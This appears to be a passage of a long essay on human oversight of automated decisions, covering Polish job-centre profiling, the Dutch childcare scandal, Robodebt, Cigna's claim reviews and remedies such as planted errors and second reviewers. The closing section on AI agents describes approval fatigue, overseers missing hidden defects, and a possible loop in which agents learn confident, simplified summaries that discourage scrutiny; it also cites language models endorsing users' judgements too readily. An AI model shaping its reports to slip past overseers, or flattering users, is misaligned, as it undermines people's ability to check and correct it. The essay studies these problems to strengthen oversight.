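The results of single studies like these depend a lot on the particular system and the people using it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference. But in the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

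The gain over people working alone matters little to an agency that would otherwise let software decide, because it needs to know whether adding a caseworker beats the software alone. Comparing the combination with whichever of the two is more accurate does not fully answer that question either. Suppose the software is right in 70% of cases, the caseworker alone in 90%, and the two together in 80%. Adding the caseworker improves on the software alone, even though the caseworker would do better still without the software.

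An earlier analysis by the same team, published in 2024 and mostly about older kinds of AI, comes closer to the agency's question. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses were in decision-making tasks, the kind overseers do, while people and AI did well together at creating content.

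These averages are very uncertain. In the 2026 analysis, only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and removing the outliers shrinks the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. The pooled experiments measured accuracy, speed and creativity in very different tasks. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for the analysis, with small checks by the researchers. In many of the experiments, people did a task with the AI's help rather than reviewing a finished decision with the power to reverse it. The pooled figures also don't give extra weight to the errors that most harm the people affected.

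Some of the losses may be avoidable. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the comparison cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 data and found more promising results where people received explanations and learned how their decisions had turned out.

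### When the system is the better judge

A caseworker can improve on a system that is more accurate than she is, but only if she overrides it selectively. Suppose that 50 of the system's 1,000 flags are wrong, and that the caseworker would judge 80% of them correctly on her own. If she replaces every flag with her own judgment, she corrects 40 wrong flags but reverses 190 correct ones, so the errors rise from 50 to 200.

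If she instead lifts a flag only when she has evidence the system never saw, such as a bill of sale for the claimant's car, she might lift 30% of the wrong flags and 0.5% of the right ones. She would spare 15 wrongly flagged people, drop about 5 correct flags and reduce the errors to 40, even though she is still a weaker judge than the system overall. The best bail judges seem to have improved on their algorithm in roughly this way, and the Allegheny staff had the family's real history when the model had zeros in its place.

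This is a narrower job than the one in the argument from individual judgement, where she weighs the whole case and decides what is fair. Here she has to leave most flags alone, including some she doubts, because her doubts are less reliable than the system. If she feels that a claimant deserves better but has no new facts, acting on the feeling will probably make the decisions less accurate. Some defenders of human judgement would reply that accuracy is the wrong measure when a decision depends on what someone deserves. The formula can't be used to answer this objection, because it applies only where a flag can be right or wrong.

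Her advantage may also be temporary. If the agency lets claimants upload documents and the software can read them, the software will have the bill of sale too, and it would make fewer mistakes about car sales for her to correct. Her remaining advantage would be in learning facts that claimants will tell a person but not a form, and in catching faults like the one in Allegheny, where the software used wrong data and had no way to detect the error. If the agency kept her to catch those faults, she would have to read hundreds of correct flags for each one that needed correcting.

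## Oversight in name only

Bail judges and child welfare staff who see a risk score can change what happens to a defendant or a family, even if they often do it badly. In other offices, oversight is nominal. A person signs off on a system's outputs, but the outcomes are the same as if nobody had looked.

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, ask whether a person influences a decision and, separately, whether she appears to. On their definition, she is in the loop only if she has some meaningful discretion over particular cases, such as granting a benefit or moving a file up the queue. Combining the two questions gives four arrangements, which could look like this in a benefits office:

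| | Someone has real influence | Nobody has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to decide** | Manifest humanity: a caseworker studies the file and decides | Skeuomorphic humanity: a caseworker signs whatever the system flags |
| **Software appears to decide** | Faux automation: a clerk secretly chooses who gets the "automatic" letter | Full automation: software suspends payments and the letter admits it |

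A person can appear to oversee an automated decision without having any power to change it. Such a person resembles what designers call a skeuomorphic feature, which imitates an older technology without doing its job, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a vehicle registration office who rejects an insurance card because it is on a phone and not on paper. The driver sees a human and assumes that a good argument might work, but the clerk has no authority to make exceptions. If a machine had rejected the card, the driver would at least have known that arguing was useless.

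Having a person deliver a decision can still be worthwhile. Many people think a doctor should tell a patient in person that she is dying, although this does not change the diagnosis. But a claimant who has lost her income also wants someone who can change the decision. Oversight in name only harms voters too, because they can hardly debate whether software should decide about benefits if they believe officials are deciding.

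### Four minutes per person

Oversight can become nominal even when nobody orders staff to obey a computer. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that software answered eight of the system's 24 questions from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, while those in the third, about a third of everyone profiled, could get almost none.

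The counsellor could replace the system's profile with another. She had met the person and entered most of the answers, so she knew more than many overseers do. Yet in the labour ministry's early figures, only 0.58% of profiles had been changed, although about half of the counsellors had changed at least one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, put the rate below 4%.

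According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, job centre staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. Only counsellors who changed the software's result had to type a justification, and they saw a green warning that the system registered every change. Job centres with better results also received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses, so counsellors had little reason to argue for someone the system classified as hard to employ.

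In one short-staffed office, counsellors saw 60 to 70 people a day for about 7 minutes each. With 65 people, the interviews alone take more than seven and a half hours. If a counsellor disagreed with one result in ten and took ten minutes to justify each change, she would need another 65 minutes and would have to see about nine fewer people.

Other offices were faster. The national average was 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and in 2015 more than two thirds of interviews took no more than four. In four minutes, a counsellor who spent 15 seconds on each of the sixteen questions would have no time left to think about the result. Automation bias may have played a part too, but even an unbiased counsellor would have struggled to do much better. *How Context Matters* (2025), a study of the same system, looks beyond the overseer's psychology and finds that policy, organisation, professional norms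 and technology all affect how well frontline staff can oversee a system.

The override rate misses some of what the counsellors did. One question was about why the person found it hard to get work, and homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" as the closest answer, while others made sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors also skipped questions if they thought they knew the answer.

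So the counsellors had a good deal of influence, but nobody could see them use it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues would call the override button skeuomorphic humanity and the data entry faux automation. An unemployed person might blame the formula for a bad result when the cause was a box her counsellor had ticked.

She could not have found out, because the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the possible answers from interviewees. One man told the researchers that the questions had surprised him and he did not know which profile he was in. The ministry's handbook treated willingness to work without a contract as a sign of a good attitude, although Polish law requires employers to provide a written one. People in the third profile lost access to training and subsidised jobs, and nobody in any profile could appeal. By the standards of the fired teachers in Washington,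 it is hard to see how the people being profiled could reasonably have endorsed this.

### A score without reasons

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk classification model that the Dutch tax authority used to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. When the model flagged someone, an official had to review the case by hand. But the official received no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

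It is hard to check a conclusion without knowing the reasons for it. If the official had known why a score was high, she could have asked for the missing invoice when the reason was a gap in the childcare invoices, and ignored or reported the score when the reason was that the parent was not Dutch. Knowing only that something was probably wrong, she could search the file until she found an irregularity, which most files contain.

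The missing reasons also harmed the parents. EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* connects the official's lack of information to the experience of parents who tried to find out what mistake they had made. Because the official did not know the reasons, she could not give them to the parents, which is a failure of answerability even when the model was right.

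The model also adapted during use, and Amnesty International found a discriminatory loop in which it flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch nationals. Overseers might have broken the loop if they could have seen that nationality affected the scores.

The authorities accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, as Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports. Some parents developed mental health problems, and some families broke up. The parliamentary inquiry behind the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) looked at the government's whole fraud policy, including parliament's own role. That scope matters because the model was only part of the scandal. Officials also searched by hand for every applicant of a certain nationality after suspecting some people with links to that nationality. A better explanation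 of the model's scores would not have stopped officials who were willing to search by nationality.

### Faces in a London crowd

In the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition in London, cameras scanned people in the street and software compared their faces with a list of wanted people. When the software found a match, officers could look at both pictures before deciding whether to stop the person.

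Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who observed six of the trials, counted 42 matches. Officers judged 26 of them (62%) credible, but could confirm only eight (19%) as correct. Green cites their finding that officers judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. The gap is slightly uncertain, because four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd before anyone could stop them. Officers stopped the other 22, and 14 of those were the wrong person.

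This oversight was poor, but it was more than nominal. The officers rejected 16 matches, and most of those people were probably innocent passers-by whom police would have stopped if they had relied on the software alone. The 14 others lost some time and, for a few minutes, their freedom to walk away. Green describes a much more serious case, in which police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong.

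### A signature every 1.2 seconds

Reviews at the American health insurer Cigna look far more nominal, if the allegations are true. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in March 2023 that Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether the test or treatment on a claim was one the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, a company doctor signed the refusal. ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

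At that speed, one doctor could sign all 300,000 refusals in 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, which would require about 78 doctors working full-time for the two months. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they had signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. They had the medical training and, on paper, the authority to disagree, but they had not looked at the information they needed to do so.

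Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The company rejects the accusations and says that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also says that the check comes after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. That would limit the harm, but the patient still gets the bill. She also doesn't get the medical judgement that the doctor's signature implies, and she may see little point in challenging a doctor. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

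### What Australia took away

Australia's welfare agency had long compared the income that benefit recipients declared with their tax records. Officers investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for payroll records. Under a scheme that began in 2015 and became known as Robodebt, the government removed most of these human checks. Software did most of the work and, at the scheme's height, started about 20,000 cases a week.

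The software often took a person's income for the year and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$13,000 in all, then lost her job and claimed benefits until June. Averaging would make it appear that she had earned A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, when she had earned nothing. The agency would tell her she had been overpaid unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

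An officer with the payroll records would have seen the mistake immediately. Without that check, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. In 2023, the royal commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt is good evidence that human involvement restrains the state by slowing it down. Starting 20,000 cases a week by hand would have taken about 52 times as many officers, and no government would have paid for that. But a nominal check would not have restrained the state, because one official signing at the speed ProPublica reported at Cigna could have approved a week's cases in under seven hours. The letters would then have come with an official's approval, and people might have taken longer to realise that nobody had checked their debts.

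### Who gets the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, describes the human operator of an automated system as a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator takes the blame when the system fails, even if they had very little control, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it.

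Green makes the same complaint about government. Agency leaders decide how a system works, but rules on human oversight shift responsibility to frontline staff, who are relatively powerless. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls such staff "a human fig-leaf for automated decisions".

The Polish system shows that fear of blame can also affect decisions before anything goes wrong. Its software recorded when a counsellor changed a profile, so she was most exposed to blame when she disagreed with the software. Elish's operators, by contrast, are blamed for failing to step in. A sensible counsellor who fears both kinds of blame will probably worry more about the kind recorded under her name, and that fear helps to make the oversight nominal.

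The affected person is worse off too. If an agency disciplines the official who confirmed a wrong suspension, the claimant may feel that somebody has been held responsible, but the fault in the system remains and will harm the next claimant. The official's apology is also worth less if she could not have decided otherwise.

Blame sometimes reaches the people in charge. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare scandal in January 2021, and the Robodebt commission severely criticised ministers and senior civil servants. But those results required national scandals and came years after the first families lost their money. When a failure is smaller, a caseworker is more likely to take the blame.

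### How a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Green, who surveyed laws that require a human check, thinks these laws can do harm even when nobody gets blamed. A city council might reject a system it knew to be biased, but approve it once somebody promises that a person will review every result. If the reviews do not work, the city ends up using a biased system that the council would otherwise have rejected.

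Green's examples include the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider COMPAS scores. The court required the scores to come with a list of warnings about the tool, but also praised such tools for their reliability. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent, because there is no reason to use scores to improve sentencing if they can't change any sentences.

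Officials in Rotterdam gave the same kind of reassurance about an algorithm that the city had used to select welfare recipients for investigation. Journalists reconstructed the algorithm and found that being a woman, a parent, young or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's score, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The director of the city's income department replied that human consultants always assessed flagged recipients and decided whether to remove their benefits.

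Even if that is true and the consultants were excellent, a single mother whom the algorithm selected partly because she was a single mother still has a complaint. The investigation itself is intrusive and frightening, and the algorithm had picked her for it before a consultant opened her file.

Green concludes that the government should improve or stop using any system that is so flawed that staff must override it often, or that ignores something essential to the decision. This seems right about bias, but too strict about missing facts. No benefits system will ever have data on everything that might matter, and one that handles ordinary incomes well could reasonably leave car sales to a caseworker.

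Green's argument also assumes that overseers fail. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, so the public there had some reason to feel reassured. The argument is strongest where oversight is nominal, because nominal oversight fails by definition. But governments do not always need to offer that reassurance. Australia's government went ahead with Robodebt after removing most of the officers from the process.

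### Were the staff right to agree?

A defender of the Polish system could say that counsellors changed few profiles because few needed changing. Outsiders usually can't check that claim, but here they can because the ministry changed the formula.

The law required each person's profile to give her the help appropriate to her needs. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed. People's needs had not changed, so if each person had one appropriate profile, at least one of the two formulas was wrong for each person reclassified. At least one formula must therefore have misclassified more than 5% of the unemployed, over eight times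 the share of profiles that counsellors changed in the early figures.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office also found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third profile. The counsellors were therefore agreeing with a system that made many mistakes, often ones they couldn't have detected in an interview. For example, a counsellor could see that a man was homeless, but not that the ministry had decided in advance how many people like him would get help.

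A better reply is that agencies can repair nominal oversight. The Dutch tax authority could have shown its officials the reasons for each score, and the Polish ministry could have required counsellors to briefly justify accepting a profile as well as changing one. These changes would cost little. Longer interviews would cost more, since going from five minutes to fifteen takes three times as many counsellors, and Poland already had an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor. Agencies often buy these systems to save staff time. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that putting people back into a process goes against the economic interests of whoever automated it.

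Staff may also need to relearn how to disagree with the system. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people who received direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more over time. When it later gave them wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A counsellor who has accepted thousands of results with four minutes for each may keep accepting them when she has fifteen minutes.

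In an official evaluation, 44% of Poland's job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. The government abolished the system in 2019 rather than trying to fix it, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute which data the system could use. The ruling did not depend on how rarely counsellors changed the profiles the computer assigned.

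## What makes oversight effective

Poland's counsellors had too little time, the Dutch tax officials did not know the reasons for the scores, and Cigna's doctors allegedly never opened the files. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to sort such failures. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

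- **Causal power.** She can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her no such power, and neither does an objection that her employer always ignores.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough to see that something is wrong and what would put it right. Her knowledge does not have to be perfect.
- **Self-control.** She can choose any action open to her and carry it out. An exhausted person may be unable to, and so may someone whose job is so dull that anybody's mind would wander.
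- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversaw university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use his position to reject applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly.

On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result. So if an agency could not fairly blame a caseworker for a wrong suspension, she was not an effective overseer. Power may also affect how overseers see their role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt that they knew less and had less to do with its crash than people who had such a choice.

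The conditions are less useful for predicting how many errors an overseer will catch. The Greek teachers could see which answers were right and were free to change the mark, yet many left it far too low. Sterz and colleagues could reply that the mark already on the page had undermined the teachers' epistemic access, but we would know this only because they got the mark wrong. An overseer could also meet all four conditions without giving a claimant a reason or a hearing. Sterz and colleagues mention human autonomy as a different possible goal of oversight but set it aside.

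In a framework from a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions but judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. They also break knowledge into three requirements: the information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A clearer screen would help a caseworker notice an odd payment, but not if the bank statement is missing. They add that an intervention must be feasible as well as permitted. A caseworker who is allowed to lift a flag will rarely do so if it takes two hours of paperwork.

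The EDPS adopted the four conditions in its 2025 report and made organisations responsible for meeting them. It wants overseers to have stable contracts, healthy hours and no reason to fear punishment for overriding the system. In May 2026 it turned this advice into a self-assessment for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The items include a maximum caseload per shift, written authority to override, and the right to halt the whole system without reprisal.

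The EDPS also says that nobody should deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. By that standard, the hypothetical benefits system, in which more than six in ten flags are wrong, should not suspend anyone's benefits. It might be acceptable if a flag only prompted a caseworker to ask the claimant a question.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The easiest remedy is to warn overseers that the system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease from the mix of dark and light cells in a tissue sample. An AI advised them on 60 samples and gave wrong advice on ten of them, all with the same mix of cells.

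In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time misjudged 13% of these ten samples. Those told that it was right 80% of the time misjudged 20%, and those told nothing about its accuracy misjudged 29%. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but the difference between the groups told one or the other was not statistically significant. Students told the error rate did significantly better than those told nothing only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

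In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and wrong cut errors on these samples from about 30% to 17%. The third experiment repeated the warning with new participants, and it made almost no difference. Participants who were warned misjudged 32% of the samples and those who weren't misjudged 35%, while people who worked without AI misjudged 4%. For this task, removing the AI prevented far more errors than warning participants about it.

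The warning may still have had some lasting benefit. After the researchers switched the AI off, participants who had used it without a warning kept repeating its mistake more often than people who had never used it. Participants who had received a warning did not differ significantly from either group.

Participants who noticed the AI's errors also estimated fairly accurately how common they were. In the third experiment, they put the error rate at about 20%, when it was 17%. They evidently found it harder to decide which advice to reject than to estimate how often the AI was wrong.

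The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act puts this duty on the provider, although the bias arises when the deployer's staff use the system. The provider can display a warning on the screen but cannot reduce the staff's caseload. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

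**Explanations** have produced mixed results. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations can reduce excessive reliance. People valued explanations most when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and there was a reward for getting the answer right. A 2024 meta-analysis that Vicente and Matute cite found that explanations made no significant difference overall to how well people and AI performed together.

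One possible reason for the mixed results is that some explanations help people check an output, while others only make it sound sensible. An explanation such as "irregular income pattern" could persuade a caseworker to confirm almost any flag. If the explanation were "one payment of €4,000 on 3 March, counted as wages", she would know which line of the bank statement to read. The second explanation would also help the claimant, who needs to know what to dispute, so an agency has good reason to provide it even if it does not improve the caseworker's accuracy.

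**Training on known errors** looks more promising. According to the EDPS, people who experience a system's failures during training are less prone to automation bias afterwards. It recommends that training include real cases where the system was wrong and instructions on how to respond. A benefits agency could train reviewers on a mix of fifty suspensions that claimants had overturned on appeal and fifty correct ones.

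Sterz and colleagues note that studies of training have found inconsistent effects. Some people who see an AI fail early on become too reluctant to use it, so a caseworker trained on its mistakes might lift more correct flags as well as more mistaken ones. The agency can train her only on mistakes it has already found, so if no claimant has yet appealed a flag over a car sale, her training will not include such a case.

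### Remedies that are mostly recommendations

Regulators recommend several other measures because they seem sensible or have worked in other fields, but there is much less evidence that these measures improve decisions about benefits, jobs or loans.

**Planted errors** are a technique from airport security. Software occasionally inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a bag, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught it. The EDPS says this keeps screeners attentive, and its checklist proposes simulated anomalies for other overseers, as long as the tests harm nobody. The technique may not work as well in a benefits office, because wrong benefit decisions are much harder to define than weapons.

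Planting wrong flags would still help an agency measure a caseworker's detection rate, which it normally cannot work out because it does not know which of the flags she confirmed were wrong. If it planted 20 wrong flags and she lifted eight, it could estimate her rate at 40%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. With 200 planted flags and 80 lifted, the range would shrink to between 33% and 47%. The agency could measure her wrongful override rate in the same way, using flags it knew to be right. But the estimated detection rate would be too high if the planted errors were more obvious than real ones.

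Common sense strongly supports **limits on caseload**, as Ben's one minute per file suggests. A caseworker who spends 15 minutes on each file can review 28 in seven hours, so a cap of 100 files per shift would not protect anyone. But the teachers' experiment suggests that more time does not guarantee better checking. Research on time pressure mostly shows that haste makes errors worse, which doesn't establish that a particular cap prevents them.

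The way overseers use their time may matter as much as the amount they have. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases.

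Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal way to divide the work. The system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. In experiments, this has improved accuracy in some tasks. The method would not help the claimant if the only answer in the set were that her car money was wages, because no person would then see her file.

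**A second reviewer** can help or harm claimants depending on who has the final say. Take the earlier example of a caseworker who lifts 40% of wrong flags and 2% of right ones, when 50 of 1,000 flags are wrong. Add a colleague who is equally good and whose mistakes are independent of hers:

| Rule | People spared a wrongful suspension | Correct flags dropped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 19 |
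| Two reviewers, either can lift a flag | 32 | 38 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to lift it | 8 | fewer than 1 |

The second rule protects the most claimants. The third produces the fewest errors overall, but leaves 42 people wrongly suspended. An agency could call either arrangement "two-person review", so a law that requires two reviewers should also specify what happens when they disagree. The EDPS wants a documented way to break ties, but lets the organisation choose the method.

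The benefit also depends on whether the reviewers are independent. The EDPS distinguishes reviews in which the second person sees the first person's decision from those in which both decide separately. Even reviewers who decide separately will make the same mistake if neither has the bank statement. Each may also rely on the other to be careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

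**Publishing override and error rates** would let outsiders see whether oversight was nominal. The EDPS recommends that organisations measure error detection and how often people override the system, and report the results to management, but it does not recommend publishing them. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. As with RisCanvi in Catalonia, that figure alone does not show whether the officers were careful.

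Publishing override rates could also backfire. If the agency expected every caseworker to override 5% of flags, an anxious one might override a few at random to reach her target. It would be safer to publish the rates together with results from planted errors and the share of suspensions that claimants overturned on appeal. Even then, the figures could only show the public that something was wrong, and somebody would still need the power to fix it.

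### Overseeing the organisation

All these measures depend on an agency that wants its overseers to succeed, but Johann Laux proposes assuming the opposite. According to the EDPS's summary of his idea of "institutionalised distrust", democracies earn trust by planning for officials who are biased, self-interested or wrong, and they should also plan for overseers with the same faults.

Laux suggests six principles. An organisation should justify in writing why it needs the system. Overseers should serve for limited terms or rotate, make important decisions collectively and have narrowly defined powers. People should be able to challenge the oversight in court. The organisation should disclose how its oversight works, including any test results.

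The last two principles would do most to reduce domination, because they give people outside the agency some power over it. Rotation and group decisions may reduce individual bias, but ten caseworkers with the same manager and targets can all defer to the same system. The EDPS cites a study suggesting that institutionalised distrust might fail where an organisation's norms are biased. Laux accepts that such distrust would not make systems free of risk.

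Green would require an agency to justify a system before using it. The agency would have to show that the system is suitable for the decision, provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, and then win public approval. In Poland, the ministry might have asked fifty counsellors to review profiles with known errors, allowing four minutes for each profile. If they had caught hardly any of the errors, the ministry would have had to lengthen the interviews, change the system or give it up. The burden of proof belongs with the agency because it wants to use the system and can afford to run the test.

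Public approval is a weaker safeguard for the people affected, who are often an unpopular minority. Voters might approve a harsh system for detecting benefit fraud because they don't expect it to score them. A vote that claimants are bound to lose would not by itself pass Pettit's tough-luck test. The EDPS also supports public evaluation, but says lawmakers should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights. It also wants organisations to involve affected groups in designing systems.

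Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that even good rules neglect the relationships that make someone a competent overseer. A caseworker learns what odd payments mean partly by asking colleagues. If an automated score looks certain, she may stop asking. She also needs to be able to talk to the developers and to the people whose cases she decides.

Banks supports the concern about colleagues with a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. This suggests that an AI could be a poor substitute for a critical colleague, but a fraud-scoring system that contradicts a claimant is very different. Banks's argument is mainly theoretical, but it fits Allegheny County, where hotline staff had heard the calls themselves.

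All of this costs money. In the example above, adding a second reviewer who can lift a flag on their own takes 250 more hours, at 15 minutes a flag. It saves 12 more people from wrongful suspension, which is nearly 21 hours of work per person. Testing staff, holding public consultations and training people on past errors would add to the cost.

Delay can also harm the people oversight is supposed to protect, for instance when a family waits for money while two people check a decision in its favour. The agency could let approvals through immediately and review only refusals and suspensions, but it would then make some overpayments.

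An agency can reasonably cite cost for not applying every remedy to every decision, but cost doesn't excuse ineffective oversight. If a system saves money only when nobody checks it properly, the savings come partly from the people it wrongly refuses. The agency should count those people's losses when it decides whether to buy the system. It should also compare the system with its old procedure, which may have been slow and full of mistakes too.

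### When the system takes many steps

Most of the systems discussed so far produce one output for a person to check. An AI agent instead carries out a series of steps towards a goal and often chooses the steps itself. A benefits agency might use one to gather a claimant's bank records, write to her employer, calculate what she owes and draft a letter to her. A claimant might use one to fill in her application.

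*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make oversight harder and erode the skills it requires. The overseer has to follow the agent's plan, tool use and actions, which often unfold faster than she can read. Many agents stop to ask for permission, and people who receive many such requests can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they are approving.

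Small error rates also compound over many steps. An agent that completes each step correctly 98% of the time will complete all ten steps of a task correctly only 82% of the time, if its errors are independent and it never corrects them. A caseworker who sees only the final letter has little chance of noticing that the agent misread a payment in step two. If she has to approve all ten steps for every claimant, she may soon approve them without thinking.

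Software developers who use agents to write code already face this problem. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines the shortcuts they use to cope with overseeing these agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on several coding tasks. They ran tests and inspected the results, but their checks did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. To tell whether its overseers were effective, an agency would therefore have to plant a defect and see whether they found it, rather than ask them or count their checks.

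The argument about skill goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. As a system takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that overseeing a system erodes the overseer's skills.

That slogan goes somewhat beyond the evidence Gaube and colleagues present. They cite research that links extended use of AI to weaker critical thinking, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But having an essay written is different from checking one, and a brain measurement does not show that anyone has become worse at spotting errors. Gaube and colleagues also report that people have lost expertise in safety-critical work, and cite a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies with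 AI. Caseworkers are probably susceptible to the same loss.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train agents on signals of user approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident, simplified summaries, which would make the next overseer even less likely to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from how developers train agents and have not measured it.

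Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that better tools would help, but a log is useful only to someone alert and skilled enough to read it, and no interface can shorten that person's shift. The third is that developers will make agents so reliable that oversight becomes unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail someone.

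The third objection is a little stronger. As with simpler systems, an agent can be imperfect and still do better alone than with a bored caseworker. More reliable agents would weaken the case for checking every step, but someone would still have to be able to recognise a rare but serious failure, and that person would have even less chance to practise.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that are largely untested for agents. They recommend limiting what an agent may do without permission, so that people make fewer but more important decisions. In the benefits office, the agent might collect records freely but need approval to stop a payment. It could present related steps together, so that the caseworker reviews one complete calculation instead of ten requests. They also suggest breaks, rotation and planted errors, which can reveal an overseer's lapse even when she hasn't noticed it.

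A claimant who uses an agent both oversees it and is affected by what it does. If she approves its requests without reading them, her application may contain claims she never meant to make, and she may be held responsible for them. She has no employer to train her or lighten her caseload, so the design of the agent matters more for her than any rule about staffing. She has a better chance of deciding what she wants to say if the agent stops once, before it submits the form, and shows her each answer in plain language.

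For professional overseers, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI. A caseworker might decide every twentieth claim from the original documents, which would maintain her skills and let the agency compare her decisions with the AI agent's. But this would be slow, and managers under pressure would be tempted to cancel it. The harm from cancelling it might not show for years, because experienced staff would still remember how to do the work.

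## What affected people can do for themselves

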